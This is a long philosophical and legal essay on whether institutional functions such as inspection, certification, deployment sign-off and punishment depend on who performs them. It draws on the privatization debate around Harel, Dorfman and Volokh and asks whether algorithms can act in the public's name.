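# Whether institutional oversight depends on who performs it, and whether it can be automated

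## Institutional functions and the people who perform them

Institutional oversight is the work by which regulators, inspectors, auditors, courts and review committees check what other people and organisations do, and approve it or stop it. Most societies leave this work to people in official positions. An inspector decides whether a boiler may run, a medicines agency whether a drug may go on sale, and a manager at a software company whether a new system is ready for customers. Computer programs can now do much of the looking, measuring and comparing behind such decisions. Whether they could do all the work of oversight depends partly on how good the programs are and partly on what kind of task oversight is. For some tasks, such as cleaning a floor, only the result matters, while others, such as apologising, are worth little unless the right person does them.

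Lawyers and political philosophers have long argued over a closely related question, prompted by governments that handed public services to private companies from the 1970s and 1980s onwards. Much of the vocabulary below comes from that argument, in which the alternative to an official was usually a contractor rather than a machine.

### Institutions, offices and functions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, an organised institution consists of a structure of roles, each with its own tasks and rules for carrying them out. The roles depend on one another (in a hospital, the surgeon cannot begin until the anaesthetist has done her part), and some rank above others. An *office* is such a role together with its powers, and an *office-holder* is whoever currently occupies it. An office is distinct from its holder; the US Supreme Court would still have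 been the Supreme Court with someone else in one of its seats. *Institutional Operability* (Bocchiola and Ceva, 2023) gives the example of a surgeon, who in putting on the scrubs acquires rights and duties that allow her to sedate another person and cut his chest open. Anyone else who did that would be committing an assault. A *function* is a job that an institution or an office exists to do.

Both accounts assign institutional roles to human beings. The encyclopedia describes a structure of roles "occupied by human persons", with buildings and raw materials as extra components, and Bocchiola and Ceva hold that people occupy institutional roles "characteristically (not just incidentally)". Taken as a definition, this would mean that a program could be equipment, like the X-ray machine, but never an office-holder. But a definition drawn from institutions as they have existed so far cannot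 establish that they must stay that way.

Bocchiola and Ceva go beyond a definition by contrasting two kinds of staff: those who follow rules, as a brigade of French pastry cooks follows a recipe, and those who work out together what their institution is for and answer to one another for how they pursue it. For example, a surgeon who uses a different stitch from the one in the protocol must be ready to explain the choice to the nurse. When the COVID-19 pandemic came, there was no established procedure to follow. These are good reasons to want office-holders who can explain themselves and adapt, but they leave open whether only human beings can do so.

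### Certification, sign-off and judgement

*Certification* is a formal declaration, by a body with authority to make it, that something meets a standard. For example, an independent laboratory certifies an electric kettle when it issues a certificate of safety for it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies share, reserves "certification" for statements by a third party, meaning a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. If the kettle's maker prints the same statement on the box, it is a "declaration". If the maker hires an outsider but controls them, ISO/IEC still count the outsider's work as first-party. The performer's position is therefore part of what certification means, although "person or organization" allows an organisation to use machines for much of the work.

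*Deployment sign-off* is the decision to allow a system into use and accept whatever risk remains. A building manager makes such a decision when reopening a repaired lift to tenants. For US federal computer systems, the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a senior official to determine whether the risk of operating the system is acceptable, and gives accountability as the purpose. At CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, that official is the chief information officer. NIST's *authorizing official* entry defines the role as someone with the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating the system. The guidance in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a page on one of the associated security controls, describes authorisations as decisions in which senior officials "explicitly accept the risk".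 An acceptance of risk can be wise or foolish, but it is hard to see how it could be true or false in the way a certificate can.

An *oversight judgement* is an assessment of whether another agent's conduct or work is acceptable. For example, a head of department might reread some of a colleague's exam marking and decide whether it was fair. The judgement need not lead to a certificate or to anything being put into use.

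### The substitution test

The *performer* of a function is the official, contractor, committee or machine that carries it out. A function is *separable* if it is complete once the right output exists, whoever or whatever produced it. It is *performer-dependent* if it counts as performed only when a certain kind of performer carries it out, or if it loses its point when any other kind does. To tell which kind a function is, one can imagine a different performer producing the same output and ask whether the job has still been done.

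Corrosion thins the wall of a steam boiler over the years, so an inspector measures it with an ultrasonic gauge and reads 11 millimetres. If an apprentice or a crawling robot used the same gauge and also got the correct figure of 11, the measurement would be just as complete. One may trust the inspector more than the robot to get the figure right, but the test sets that worry aside by assuming that the figure is correct in each case.

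A pardon is different because its effect depends on who grants it. If the constitution gives the power to the president, a pardon written by a clerk, or by a program trained on every past pardon, has no legal effect, even if it is exactly the document the president would have signed for the same prisoner on the same grounds. The sentence stands until the president acts. Neither better drafting nor proof that the program is a wiser judge of mercy than the president would change that.

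For this test, the output must be described without mentioning the performer or the act's legal effect, for example as a figure, a text or a verdict. Otherwise the result depends only on how the output is worded. If the output of pardoning is "a pardon by the president", no substitute could ever produce it, but describing the output of measuring as "a measurement by the inspector" would make measuring performer-dependent too. If the output is "a valid pardon", then whoever produces it has pardoned someone, and pardoning looks separable from its performer.

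A boiler certificate involves both kinds of function. Someone first examines the boiler, measures its walls and compares the figures with the required thickness, and these tasks can all be separated from the person who does them. Then someone issues the certificate. If the rules reserve that power for a licensed inspector, an identical sheet from anyone else certifies nothing. ISO/IEC divide the work similarly, with separate terms for testing, reviewing the results, deciding whether they demonstrate conformity, and issuing the statement, which they call "attestation". Whether a machine could certify boilers is therefore several questions, which may well have different answers.

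The US government has had to draw such a line for contractors. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) reserves for federal employees any work so intimately related to the public interest that they must do it themselves. A function can qualify by its nature. For example, arresting a person or sentencing one to prison exercises the sovereign power of the United States, however little discretion it involves. A function can also qualify because of the discretion it involves, if it commits the government to one course among several and existing guidance does not both set the acceptable range and subject the choice to meaningful oversight. Only officials may approve federal licensing actions and inspections, but a contractor may provide inspection services under closer supervision than usual. The Office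 advises agencies to sort their work activity by activity, since one function often contains tasks of different kinds.

It also warns that a contractor's work can be so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it pre-empts the official's decision. The official then rubber-stamps the work, signing it without making their own judgement. This warning is relevant to any plan to automate the separable parts and have a human sign at the end.

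None of this is constitutional law, and the line was contested from the start. Of more than 30,350 respondents to the draft, about 30,000 sent a form letter asking for a wider definition. OPM, the federal personnel agency, nevertheless lists the policy among the requirements retained in the recent overhaul of procurement rules. But distinguishing employees from contractors does not settle how to classify software that a federal employee runs.

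"Performer-dependent" is a working label, and other writers use different terms. The Office uses "inherently governmental". *Inherently Public Goods* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) discusses goods that private bodies cannot provide even in principle. *Why Law Matters*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Harel, uses "agent-dependent" for acts that only certain sorts of agents can do. These terms are not quite synonyms. "Inherently public" implies that only the state can be the performer, whereas an apology is performer-dependent but doesn't require the state.

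### Valid, legitimate, well done

People who disagree about whether a machine could take over an official's work may be asking different questions. One is whether the act would be *valid*, meaning that it would take effect under the rules in force. Another is whether it would be *legitimate*, meaning that the machine has a right to make the decision for the people it binds. A third is whether the machine would do the work *well*.

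A licensed inspector who signs without opening the boiler does worthless work, yet the certificate may be valid until the body that issued it withdraws it. A retired inspector whose licence has lapsed may examine the same boiler carefully, find the crack and write everything down, but the resulting report is not a certificate. Legitimacy is separate from both the quality of the work and its legal validity. A president who pardons a business partner as a favour may stay within the letter of the constitution, and may even pick someone who deserves mercy, but citizens could still object that the power does not exist for that purpose.

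Much of the evidence about automation bears on one of these questions but is used to answer another. A trial in which a program finds more cracks than the inspectors do is evidence about quality. It may bear indirectly on legitimacy, since a hopelessly inaccurate regulator has a weak claim to obedience, but it doesn't affect validity. A statute that let the program issue certificates would make them valid immediately, but a citizen who thinks a person should make such decisions would still say the legislature had made a mistake. Performer-dependence that rests on validity alone is real, but it lasts only as long as the statute that requires it. An argument against automation that could hold even if the legislature changed the law has to show either that the new performer would do the work badly or that it would have no right to do it.

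### Instrumental and intrinsic reasons

Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell (2024), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, an editorial on privatization in the law journal *Jus Cogens*, call an objection *instrumental* if it concerns consequences, such as a contractor's temptation to cut corners for profit. An *intrinsic* objection is that private provision would be inappropriate even if it had no bad effects at all. Thus Harel (2008), in *Why only the state may inflict criminal sanctions*, sets the claim that the state judges wrongdoers more accurately, which would let a more accurate rival replace it, against his own claim that the state is indispensable. The editorial crosses the two kinds of objection in a table of four boxes. Applied to a machine that would replace an official, it looks like this:

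| | Intrinsic objection | No intrinsic objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental objection** | I. The machine has worse effects, and would be the wrong performer even if it had better ones | II. The machine has worse effects; keep the official until that changes |
| **No instrumental objection** | III. The machine's effects are no worse, and it is still the wrong performer | IV. No objection |

People in box I and people in box II will vote the same way while the machine performs poorly, and may not notice that they disagree. Once it improves, people in box II have no objection left, and people in box I move to box III. Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell describe as standard the view that intrinsically wrong privatization stays wrong even where it brings benefits, though they treat the relative weight of the wrong and the benefits as an open normative question. Someone in box III could consistently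 think the intrinsic wrong is real but small, and accept it if the machine prevented enough boiler explosions.

Showing that a function belongs in box III is harder than it looks. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a sceptical review of two recent books, sets out what an intrinsic objection to privatization requires. The critic must reject what Dorfman and Harel call the "interchangeability assumption", that public and private bodies can in principle perform any function and the only issue is which is more capable. (In the terms used here, that is the assumption that every function is separable.) The objection must also still hold after a clever advocate of privatization redrafts the contract to remove whatever went wrong last time, since otherwise it was only an objection to a bad contract.

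Engineers can answer some objections to automation by fixing the problem, as advocates of privatization can with some objections to privatization. If a program can't explain its decisions or nobody checks its work, they can build a better program or hire a checker. But a better program wouldn't answer the objection, right or wrong, that even a program that explained itself perfectly should not pardon anyone. Volokh allows for a case in between, where a bad effect is so closely tied to privatization that the easiest remedy is not to privatize. He might count this as an objection to privatization itself, provided the link is robust. He also criticizes those who credit the public sector with its ideals and the private sector only with a profit motive. It is just as easy to compare a conscientious inspector with a mindless machine and overlook inspectors who don't do their inspections.

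The substitution test doesn't quite separate instrumental reasons from intrinsic ones, because some instrumental reasons remain even when there is no difference in output. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy recognises "critical functions", which contractors may perform, but for which an agency must keep enough capable staff of its own to stay in control and to carry on if a contractor defaults. This is an instrumental reason to care who does the work, and it holds even if the contractor's output is faultless today. Similarly, an inspectorate that used machines for all its measuring might have nobody on staff in ten years who could tell a bad reading from a good one.

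Who performs oversight may matter for five reasons, which need separate treatment. *Standing* is the position that entitles a particular agent to do or say something to another. For example, only the creditor can forgive a debt. *Authority* is the power that rules give an office-holder to make decisions that change what other people may do. *Moral agency* is the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them, and those who appeal to it hold that some judgements should come only from a being with that ability. *Answerability* means that others can demand the overseer's reasons and impose consequences if those reasons are bad. *Independence* is the absence of ties or shared faults between the overseer and what it oversees, which is why a boiler inspector should not be related to the boiler maker.

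## Why punishment is said to need the state as its performer

Philosophers have worked out the argument from standing most fully for prisons. In 2009 Israel's High Court of Justice ruled that private prisons were unconstitutional, reasoning that only the state may administer punishment. In the 2013 lecture *The Unconvincing Case Against Private Prisons*, Feeley describes how legal philosophers then extended the court's reasoning. Volokh notes that the judges would have objected even if a private prison had treated its inmates exactly as public prisons do. American courts, by contrast, give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other inmates and beyond that attach little importance to who runs the prison.

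Alon Harel, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had made a similar case a year before the ruling. In his 2008 article Harel opposed private prisons, private probation services and shaming penalties, and his book *Why Law Matters* (2014) gives the argument at length. Its main steps are these:

1. To punish someone is, among other things, to condemn what they did.
2. What a condemnation means depends on who issues it.
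3. Only the state has the standing to condemn a crime for the whole community.
4. A private contractor cannot act in the state's name.

If all four are true, a company that locks up a burglar does not punish him. On Harel's view, nobody punishes him even if the company, which is better than any judge at working out what people deserve, correctly finds that he deserves exactly three years and holds him for that long in a decent cell.

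### Condemnation

The idea that punishment condemns is older than Harel's book. In *Judgment, Communication, and Coercion* (2015), a comment on the book, Thorburn traces the idea to the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Antony Duff. Duff begins from the respect a state owes offenders. A state that only threatens people with unpleasant consequences treats them as one might treat a dog. But a person can understand why his act was wrong, so the state ought to tell him. If deterrence were the only purpose of punishment, it would not matter who carried out the sentence. A driver who fears a fine slows down whether the police or a private company will collect it.

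Many people reject this starting point. Volokh points out that economists of law usually regard punishment as a way to encourage good behaviour, so for them the choice between public and private enforcers is a matter of convenience. He also cites the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, who objects that Harel gives no reasons to people who think punishment is mainly meant to reform offenders or give them what they deserve.

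Harel (2015), in *מדוע בכל־זאת המשפט חשוב* (roughly, "Why Law Matters Nonetheless"), replies to several critics without taking a position on what punishment essentially is. Harel argues that only the state *can* punish if condemnation is part of the definition of punishment, and that only the state *should* punish if condemnation is merely part of what makes punishment worth having. Either way, the argument can persuade only those who want punishment to express condemnation.

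One of the critics, Assaf Sharon, doubts that the message matters so much. Harel answers with the example of same-sex marriage. In some countries same-sex couples already have all the benefits of marriage, yet campaigners still want the state to recognise them as married, and some opponents who would grant the benefits fight hard against the recognition. The example shows well how much people care what the state says about them, but it is less help with prisons, because the court has already said what the state thinks before anyone chooses a jailer.

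Another critic, David Heyd, pressed Harel on what it means to call a justification "non-instrumental". It could mean that an institution is good in itself, or that it is the only way to get something else that is good. In Heyd's example, musical education is necessary for people to have the good of music, but founding an orchestra is not. Harel accepts that the claim common to all the chapters of his book is the one about necessity. His argument therefore requires only that nobody but the state could supply the condemnation, whether or not state punishment is good in itself.

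### Standing to condemn

When a driver injures a cyclist, the cyclist, a newspaper and a judge may all call him reckless in the same words, but only the judge speaks for the community. Thorburn uses grammar to explain Harel's point. The judge's sentence tells the offender not just that his act is condemned but that *we* condemn it, and it matters to him who "we" are. Harel adds that the condemner needs a "privileged status" in relation to the offender, without which the sanction is only an act of violence.

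Thorburn doubts that the sender of such a message has to deliver it in person. Governments hire advertising agencies to tell people to stop smoking or wear their seat belts, and nobody finds this odd. He thinks a firm could likewise work out the details of something as personal as an official apology, if the government had authorised the basic message.

The comparison with an advertisement fits the prison sentence, which the court has already fixed, better than it fits the daily decisions of the people who carry it out. A minister can approve a poster before anyone prints it, but nobody can approve in advance everything a guard will do over three years.

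Harel offers less argument for the claim that only the state has the standing to condemn. He holds that a judgement of wrongdoing must come from someone whose judgements can legitimately count as superior to the offender's. Thorburn, who agrees with Harel's conclusion about prisons, thinks this sounds false, since anyone can judge that the driver was reckless and tell him so. Most people feel that something is wrong with vigilantes, even efficient and honest ones, but Thorburn points out that this feeling is not by itself an argument.

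Barbara Baum Levenbook, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks Harel begs the question. One could instead say that "only the state and its duly appointed contractors" have the power to make these judgements. If an inmate asks a private warden what gives him the right to decide anything, the warden can answer that the state hired him to carry out the court's sentence. If "superior" just means that the warden's power is legitimate, Harel has assumed that a contractor's power is illegitimate.

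Harel replies that citizens are equals, so one citizen's moral opinions do not outrank another's. A warden in a public prison can say that he enforces the state's judgements. According to Harel, a private warden has to rely on his own judgements, which places the inmate under the moral opinions of an equal. Harel (2012), in *Outsourcing Violence?*, calls this an infringement of the inmate's dignity because it subjects one person's will to another's. This would explain what is wrong with a private warden who acts on his own opinions, but Harel still has to show that every private warden must do so.

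Thorburn argues that a private person may condemn a burglar, but not by locking him up, so the locking up needs a justification. He would rather base it on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy on which a free person is someone who has no master. A slave with a kind owner may have more choices than some free people, but he is still a slave because the owner may take those choices away whenever he likes. For the same reason, no private person should have discretion over another's body or property. The state may interfere with them only because it has no private interests of its own. Each time, it must be able to show that the state itself acted, that it had a legitimate public purpose, and that the interference was necessary and proportionate.

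On this account, a woman who fights off an attacker may briefly take on the state's role because no official can get there in time. A government that hires a prison company has no such excuse, because it has chosen, as ordinary policy, to give private people discretion over the basic rights of others. Thorburn also sees a problem specific to companies, whose directors have a legal duty to consider their shareholders when something happens that the contract does not cover.

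Volokh's examples are a problem for the view that force should be reserved for the state. The law lets landowners repel trespassers, shopkeepers detain suspected shoplifters and ordinary people make arrests. Some of these powers fit Thorburn's account reasonably well. In England, a private person may arrest someone only for an indictable offence (roughly, one serious enough for a jury trial), and only if no police officer is available and the suspect might otherwise cause harm or damage, or escape (Yusari Khaliliyeh, *Justifying Public Justice*, 2021). The landowner's power to repel trespassers is harder to explain as an emergency measure.

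Yusari Khaliliyeh thinks Harel's side has misunderstood why officials hold these powers. He uses the name Statism for the view that the powers are justified by some value that only officials could realise, even in principle. He argues instead that criminal law serves values that anyone could in principle realise, and that giving most of the powers to officials serves those values best and does the least harm to other values. If he is right, the fact that modern states mostly leave punishment to officials gives Harel little support, because his opponents would expect it too.

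### Who speaks for the state

A state acts through people, so Harel needs a way to tell when a person's act is also the state's. He and Avihay Dorfman, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, distinguish two ways of being faithful to a task. An agent shows *fidelity of reason* if he does what he judges the task to require, and *fidelity of deference* if he puts the state's judgement in place of his own. Even if the first agent does excellent work, they hold that it is his work and not the state's. They define public officials as agents who show fidelity of deference.

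A warden must decide whether to put a prisoner in solitary confinement for fighting, but no statute or contract covers every fight. If a private warden's contract doesn't cover this one, he does what he thinks best. A public warden will usually have to use his own judgment too, and Dorfman and Harel do not expect him to consult the minister. According to Volokh, they impose two conditions instead. The warden must belong to a "community of practice", in which officials work out together what the public interest requires. The practice must also have an "integrative form", which means that politicians may step in at any time to guide or change it, whether or not they ever do. As Thorburn explains, the deciding factor is the official's status, which makes him answerable to his political superiors for every detail of the job.

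Dorfman and Harel (2012) conclude in *The Case Against Privatization* that a contractor can conform to the state's orders but cannot execute them. They are answering people who would let companies run prisons as long as only courts pass sentence. Harel goes further and argues that a private jailer, or a soldier hired to fight a war, must first judge for himself whether the sentence or the war is just, and that he then acts on his own judgement instead of the state's. It is hard to believe that people who take jobs in private prisons actually do this. Harel may mean only that they ought to judge whether the sentence is just, but then public guards surely ought to do so too.

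Levenbook thinks that being open to the state's intervention is not enough to make an act the state's. She compares the warden with her teenage son, who drives to the shop to buy the family's groceries. She has the right to direct every turn, but if he takes a corner too fast, the decision is his. Likewise, a minister who has never heard of a prisoner has not decided to put him in solitary. It is hard to see what the public warden defers to in making that decision, beyond the rules and the sentence, which the private warden also has.

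In an article that Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell summarise, Duus-Otterstrom and the political theorist Andrei Poama conclude that arguments of this kind count against public prisons as much as private ones. If a warden's discretion means that the state is not the one punishing, this is true whoever pays the warden's salary. Duus-Otterstrom and Poama also see a special reason to avoid public prisons where the state is responsible for serious injustice against the population. This also challenges the claim about standing, because a government that has mistreated a neighbourhood for decades may be badly placed to condemn the burglars who come from it.

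Some people who clearly exercise the state's power are not open to political direction. Volokh mentions the independent commissions of the US government, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president traditionally could not remove at will (their constitutional position is now uncertain). His best example is the jury. Jurors are private citizens, the law invites them to apply their own view of what is reasonable, and a politician who tried to influence them would be guilty of jury tampering. By Dorfman and Harel's conditions, a jury does not speak for the state, even though a guilty verdict is one of the clearest cases of public condemnation.

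Dorfman and Harel's answer about independent agencies, which Volokh quotes at length, is that an official's freedom differs from a contractor's. The public may decide that it is better off if politicians leave certain experts alone. The experts' freedom then exists only to serve the public, which may take it back, so the official, in their words, "holds a mandate from the polity". A contractor "holds a right against the polity" and may insist on that right even when the public interest suffers.

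Volokh replies that the difference disappears in practice. A government that dislikes what a contractor is doing can let the contract run out, or break it and pay damages. Overruling an independent agency requires changing a statute, which may well take longer. The government can also write a contract that lets it give orders at any time and cancel without penalty. Dorfman and Harel agree that the staff of a firm under such complete control would count as public officials, but they call the case "fantastic", since the firm would have to abandon its own purposes. Volokh disagrees, because firms accept all sorts of terms if they are paid enough, just as many employees accept that their employer may dismiss them at any time.

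Volokh is more persuasive here. The distinction between a mandate and a right is real, and a prisoner could reasonably care about it, but a government can remove the contractor's right by adding a few clauses to the contract. The objection then applies only to badly drafted contracts. Dorfman and Harel would say that the well-drafted ones are not really private, but as Volokh observes, this stretches the meaning of "private" a long way. A corrupt ministry would count as private and a closely supervised company as public.

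More basically, he doubts whether anyone can act in another person's name in the demanding sense Dorfman and Harel intend. If a friend buys him a present, having honestly tried to find out what he would like, the choice is still the friend's unless it is exactly what he would have chosen. Acting in the name of a whole population is harder, because its members want different things. Dorfman and Harel admit the difficulty and ask only that an authority be representative enough, for example because people who disagree about a decision share a view of the procedure that produced it. This seems reasonable, but it makes speaking for the state a matter of degree, so a company could also do it to some degree.

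Two questions about any performer survive the criticism: who can correct it, and whether it can refuse. Neither depends on whether the performer wears a uniform or draws a salary from the state, and both can be asked about things other than people. Harel and Gadi Perl have asked them about algorithms, arguing that decisions made by algorithms are not genuinely public.

### Whether the label matters

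Jason Brennan's *Punishment, Schpunishment*, a summary of his paper *Consequences Matter More*, says that Harel has to find some "Special Feature F" that public guards have and private guards lack, and that explains why private guards cannot punish anyone. Brennan considers the candidates and argues that private guards can have them all. He seems to be right about the two conditions above, since a firm's guards could develop shared standards and take orders from a minister. He adds that even if only officials could punish, a government might still choose private "schpunishment", because other considerations could outweigh the duty to punish.

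William Edmundson, writing in the online review Jotwell, reports that the philosopher John Gardner saw no future in a "conceptual stop" to privatization and thought the whole debate too narrow. Both sides compare a public and a private performer of the same job. One company might run prisons better than the state does, and another might run the trains better, but privatizing both might still move a country from democratic oversight to oversight by the rich, a shift that comparing one service at a time would miss.

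Harel heard Gardner make these remarks, and they had some effect. In *Against Privatization as Such*, Dorfman and Harel (2015) argue that privatizing any service, not only punishment, cuts citizens off from decisions and so weakens their sense of shared responsibility. This claim is weaker than the one about prisons, because it identifies a drawback of privatization that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Volokh objects that whether privatization has this effect is a question of fact. He imagines a country where voters watch the prison companies more closely than they ever watched the public prisons, and where the companies' chief executives constantly have to explain themselves to hostile committees. It would be odd to say that those citizens were cut off from their prisons.

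Harel's later statement of his position, in *Defending Why Law Matters* (2017), is compatible with much of this. He writes that the desirability of legal institutions "does not hinge (only)" on their promoting valuable ends. The bracketed "only" leaves room for consequences to count as well, without specifying how much.

### From prisons to safety certificates

Refusing a safety certificate need not condemn anyone. An inspector may fail a boiler because its wall is too thin, even if the owner has looked after it perfectly. Harel's argument depends on condemnation, so it does not apply to such a refusal. It could apply if the inspector found that the owner had tampered with the gauge and barred him from running boilers for five years. That ban would be close to punishment, as are some other oversight judgements, such as a finding of professional misconduct.

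The claim that a statement's meaning depends on who makes it also applies to oversight, but for a different reason. A buyer learns more from an independent laboratory's certificate that a kettle is safe than from the same words from its maker, because the maker has a motive to overlook faults. The laboratory's independence is evidence that the statement is true, so buyers who could see for themselves that the kettle was safe would have little use for the laboratory. A court, by contrast, still has something to say to an offender who already knows that he did wrong.

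Certification does not seem to need the state either, since private laboratories routinely certify kettles. Dorfman and Harel's own treatment of war supports the same conclusion. They hold that a war for the state's interests, such as self-defence, must be the state's own act. But Volokh notes that they let others fight wars whose aims do not depend on any state, such as humanitarian intervention. Preventing boiler explosions also seems to be an aim that does not depend on any state.

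Thorburn's version is more promising because it does not rely on condemnation. An inspector who seals a boiler may close a factory. If Thorburn is right, the state must be able to show that this interference with the owner's property was its own act, had a public purpose and went no further than necessary. An approval can also affect people's rights if it leaves the factory's neighbours with a risk they never agreed to, although it is debatable whether a small risk is an interference. Neither case obviously requires an official to take the measurements. A machine could measure the boiler wall while an official remained responsible for the order to close the factory.

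Whose name someone acts in matters most in deployment sign-off, because whoever signs accepts a risk that will partly fall on others. How much it matters depends on the signer's discretion. A rule that any wall under eight millimetres fails leaves no room for private judgement, but a rule that the remaining risk must only be "acceptable" leaves the signer about as much freedom as the warden with the fighting prisoner. The people who will live with the risk then have good reason to ask if anyone accountable to them could have overruled the decision, regardless of whether the signer was an official, a contractor or a program.

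## Whether an algorithm can act in the name of the public

Suppose a public agency licenses steam boilers and must by law refuse a licence unless the remaining risk is acceptable. A laundry applies to run a second-hand boiler. The boiler's wall is nine millimetres thick, one more than the agency's minimum, but the agency's software, trained on twenty years of accident records, gives it a high risk score and refuses the licence. Suppose too that in trials the software predicted accidents better than the agency's inspectors did. The laundry's owner could still object that the public has not refused her a licence, because no official made the decision.

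Harel and Gadi Perl would take her side. Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell summarise Harel and Perl's article as arguing that the agent responsible for an algorithm's decision is the algorithm and not the public, so the decision is not genuinely public. Harel and Perl accept that algorithms may make better decisions than judges and officials. They also complain that algorithms cannot explain their decisions and that they give more power to people who are already powerful. Engineers or legislators might be able to fix those problems, but the claim about who is responsible is meant to hold however much the software improves.

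The claim is odd if taken literally, because nobody would sue the program or ask it to resign, and the laundry's owner would sue the agency. Harel and Perl need only the weaker claim that the refusal did not come from the public in the way an official's refusal does. Dorfman and Harel's book contains the theory that might support this weaker claim.

### For the public and in its name

In *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel contrast deciding *for* people with deciding *in their name*. Parents decide for their children, often well, but the decisions remain the parents' own. When a public institution decides, citizens should be able to regard the decision as their own. This requires *perspectivism* (the decision reflects the citizens' perspectives or is at least consistent with them) and *attributability* (the citizens are in some sense responsible for it). The responsibility is mild.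 According to a passage that Volokh quotes, a citizen does not deserve blame or prosecution for what the government does, but "cannot remain indifferent to it". If the agency closed the laundry by mistake, other citizens would have a reason to put things right that they would lack if a rival laundry had done the damage.

Dorfman and Harel defend public institutions on grounds of freedom. On their view, people whose laws are made for them by someone else remain unfree, however good the laws are. They do not argue that officials are more competent or more devoted to the public than machines, because private bodies and AI systems could in principle meet the same standards of loyalty and care.

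*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, the book's chapter on AI (Dorfman and Harel, 2024), argues that a decision counts as ours only if it is open to public discussion and meets three conditions: transparency, "particitability" (their word for being open to participation) and challengeability. Dorfman and Harel think that AI algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons that will not go away as the technology improves. The laundry's owner, for example, does not know why the score was high, her neighbours had no say in how the program weighs a boiler's age against its pressure, and if she appealed, she would have only a number to dispute.

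But the public does not debate an inspector's refusal of a single licence either. It can debate the statute, the eight-millimetre minimum and the agency's record. It could equally debate whether the agency should use the software, what the software should predict and how high a score must be for a boiler to fail inspection. Most of what officials do in an ordinary week fails the three conditions if they apply to every decision, but an agency that uses software could meet them if they apply only to policies. *Are private prisons intrinsically wrong?* (Duus-Otterström and Poama, 2023) raised the same difficulty about prisons.

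The step from "often" to "structural" is also hard to justify. If some algorithms meet the conditions, the fault lies in how the others are structured. Dorfman and Harel rule out AI only for "certain" policies and decisions, which leaves open whether boiler licences are among them.

### The obedient machine

A much simpler program refuses every boiler with a wall under eight millimetres and licenses all the rest. An inspector with the same instruction may round up a reading for a friend, or pass a wall of 7.9 millimetres because he thinks the rule is too strict. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a good official takes pride in overcoming his own opinions to do what his office requires. Dorfman and Harel use the term "fidelity of deference" for putting the public's judgement in place of one's own. If that is what acting in the public's name means, the program seems to do it better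 than any official could, because it has no opinions to overcome.

Dorfman and Harel's argument about human volunteers also bears on algorithms. In a passage Volokh quotes, they say that someone cannot become the state's agent just by resolving to take its point of view, because "there is no such ready-made perspective lying out there". Instructions leave a lot open, so officials have to work out together what the public's view is.

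This answer does not work against the simple program, because the program's instruction leaves nothing to interpret. Its refusals are those of whoever set the minimum, applied without exceptions. If the agency set the minimum properly, the refusals are presumably the agency's. The answer works better against a program whose only instruction is to refuse unacceptable risks, because that program could not start until someone told it what "acceptable" meant or it learned a meaning from the data.

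Machines may also do better than people on Dorfman and Harel's other condition, that politicians can intervene. If the minister raises the minimum to ten millimetres, a technician changes one number and every later decision uses the new minimum. Three hundred inspectors would need letters and training, and a few would keep using the old minimum of eight.

The machine's defenders could also appeal to the book's own account of authorship. Dorfman and Harel do not think citizens have to vote on something to be its authors. They value democratic procedures only as a way of bringing decisions closer to citizens' perspectives, and a program that had studied what every citizen thinks about danger and jobs might conceivably bring them closer than an election does. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers a similar proposal, to replace voting with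 a more reliable instrument, and rejects it partly because legitimacy is rooted in informed consent. Dorfman and Harel cannot easily give that reason, because they state that their idea of public autonomy makes no essential reference to actual or hypothetical assent. They would have to rely on participation instead, and explain why it matters for authorship if citizens' agreement does not.

### Attitude or disposition

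Perhaps officials and machines differ in attitude. Dorfman and Harel describe deference as a "willingness", and a program is neither willing nor unwilling. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* argues more fully that officials, judges and soldiers treat the principles they uphold as valuable in themselves, and that these principles are supposed to mean something to them beyond a calculation of probabilities.

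The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein takes the opposite view. In passages Cordelli quotes in *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, he holds that an official who has a valid mandate and stays within it acts in everyone's name, and that staying within it is a matter of "external conduct". The eight-millimetre program would pass this test if a program can hold a mandate.

Cordelli thinks the test is too easy to pass. She imagines a foreign spy who gets a government job and does it impeccably to avoid discovery. The spy aims to do everything her mandate requires. In Cordelli's view, she still does not represent the government, whereas an official who does the same work only for the pay cheque does, because the mandate excludes working for a foreign power but not working for money. Cordelli therefore requires the agent to have authority to act, and to act intentionally, for reasons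 that the authorisation does not exclude.

The example of the bored official supports the view that an algorithm can act in the public's name. If a clerk who thinks only about pay day can refuse the laundry a licence in the public's name, then acting in its name does not require caring about the public or the matter being decided. Cordelli's account still requires someone who acts intentionally, which a program may not do. But we can explain what is wrong with the spy without referring to her state of mind. She works well only while her cover depends on it, and she may one day receive other orders.

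Suppose the orders never come and never would have, and she licenses boilers faultlessly until she retires. If the truth came out, people would be furious about how she got the job, but it would be strange to disown forty years of licences. This suggests that a reliable disposition is enough for decisions like these. The performer must follow the mandate in the cases likely to come up, including those nobody checks, ignore considerations the mandate excludes, and change course when the people in charge tell it to. Condemnation may well require more, since an offender can reasonably care whether anybody means it.

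Software that learns from data can fail even this weaker test. The laundry's program learned to predict accidents without being given a definition of "acceptable", and someone chose the score above which it refuses. If boilers in poor districts burst more often because their owners could not afford repairs, the program may give the laundry a higher score because of its address, even though its boiler is in good repair. An inspector who relied on the address would probably be acting on a reason the statute excludes. Similarly, in 2013 the Dutch authorities introduced a system to detect fraud in applications for childcare benefits. It treated nationality as a risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch.

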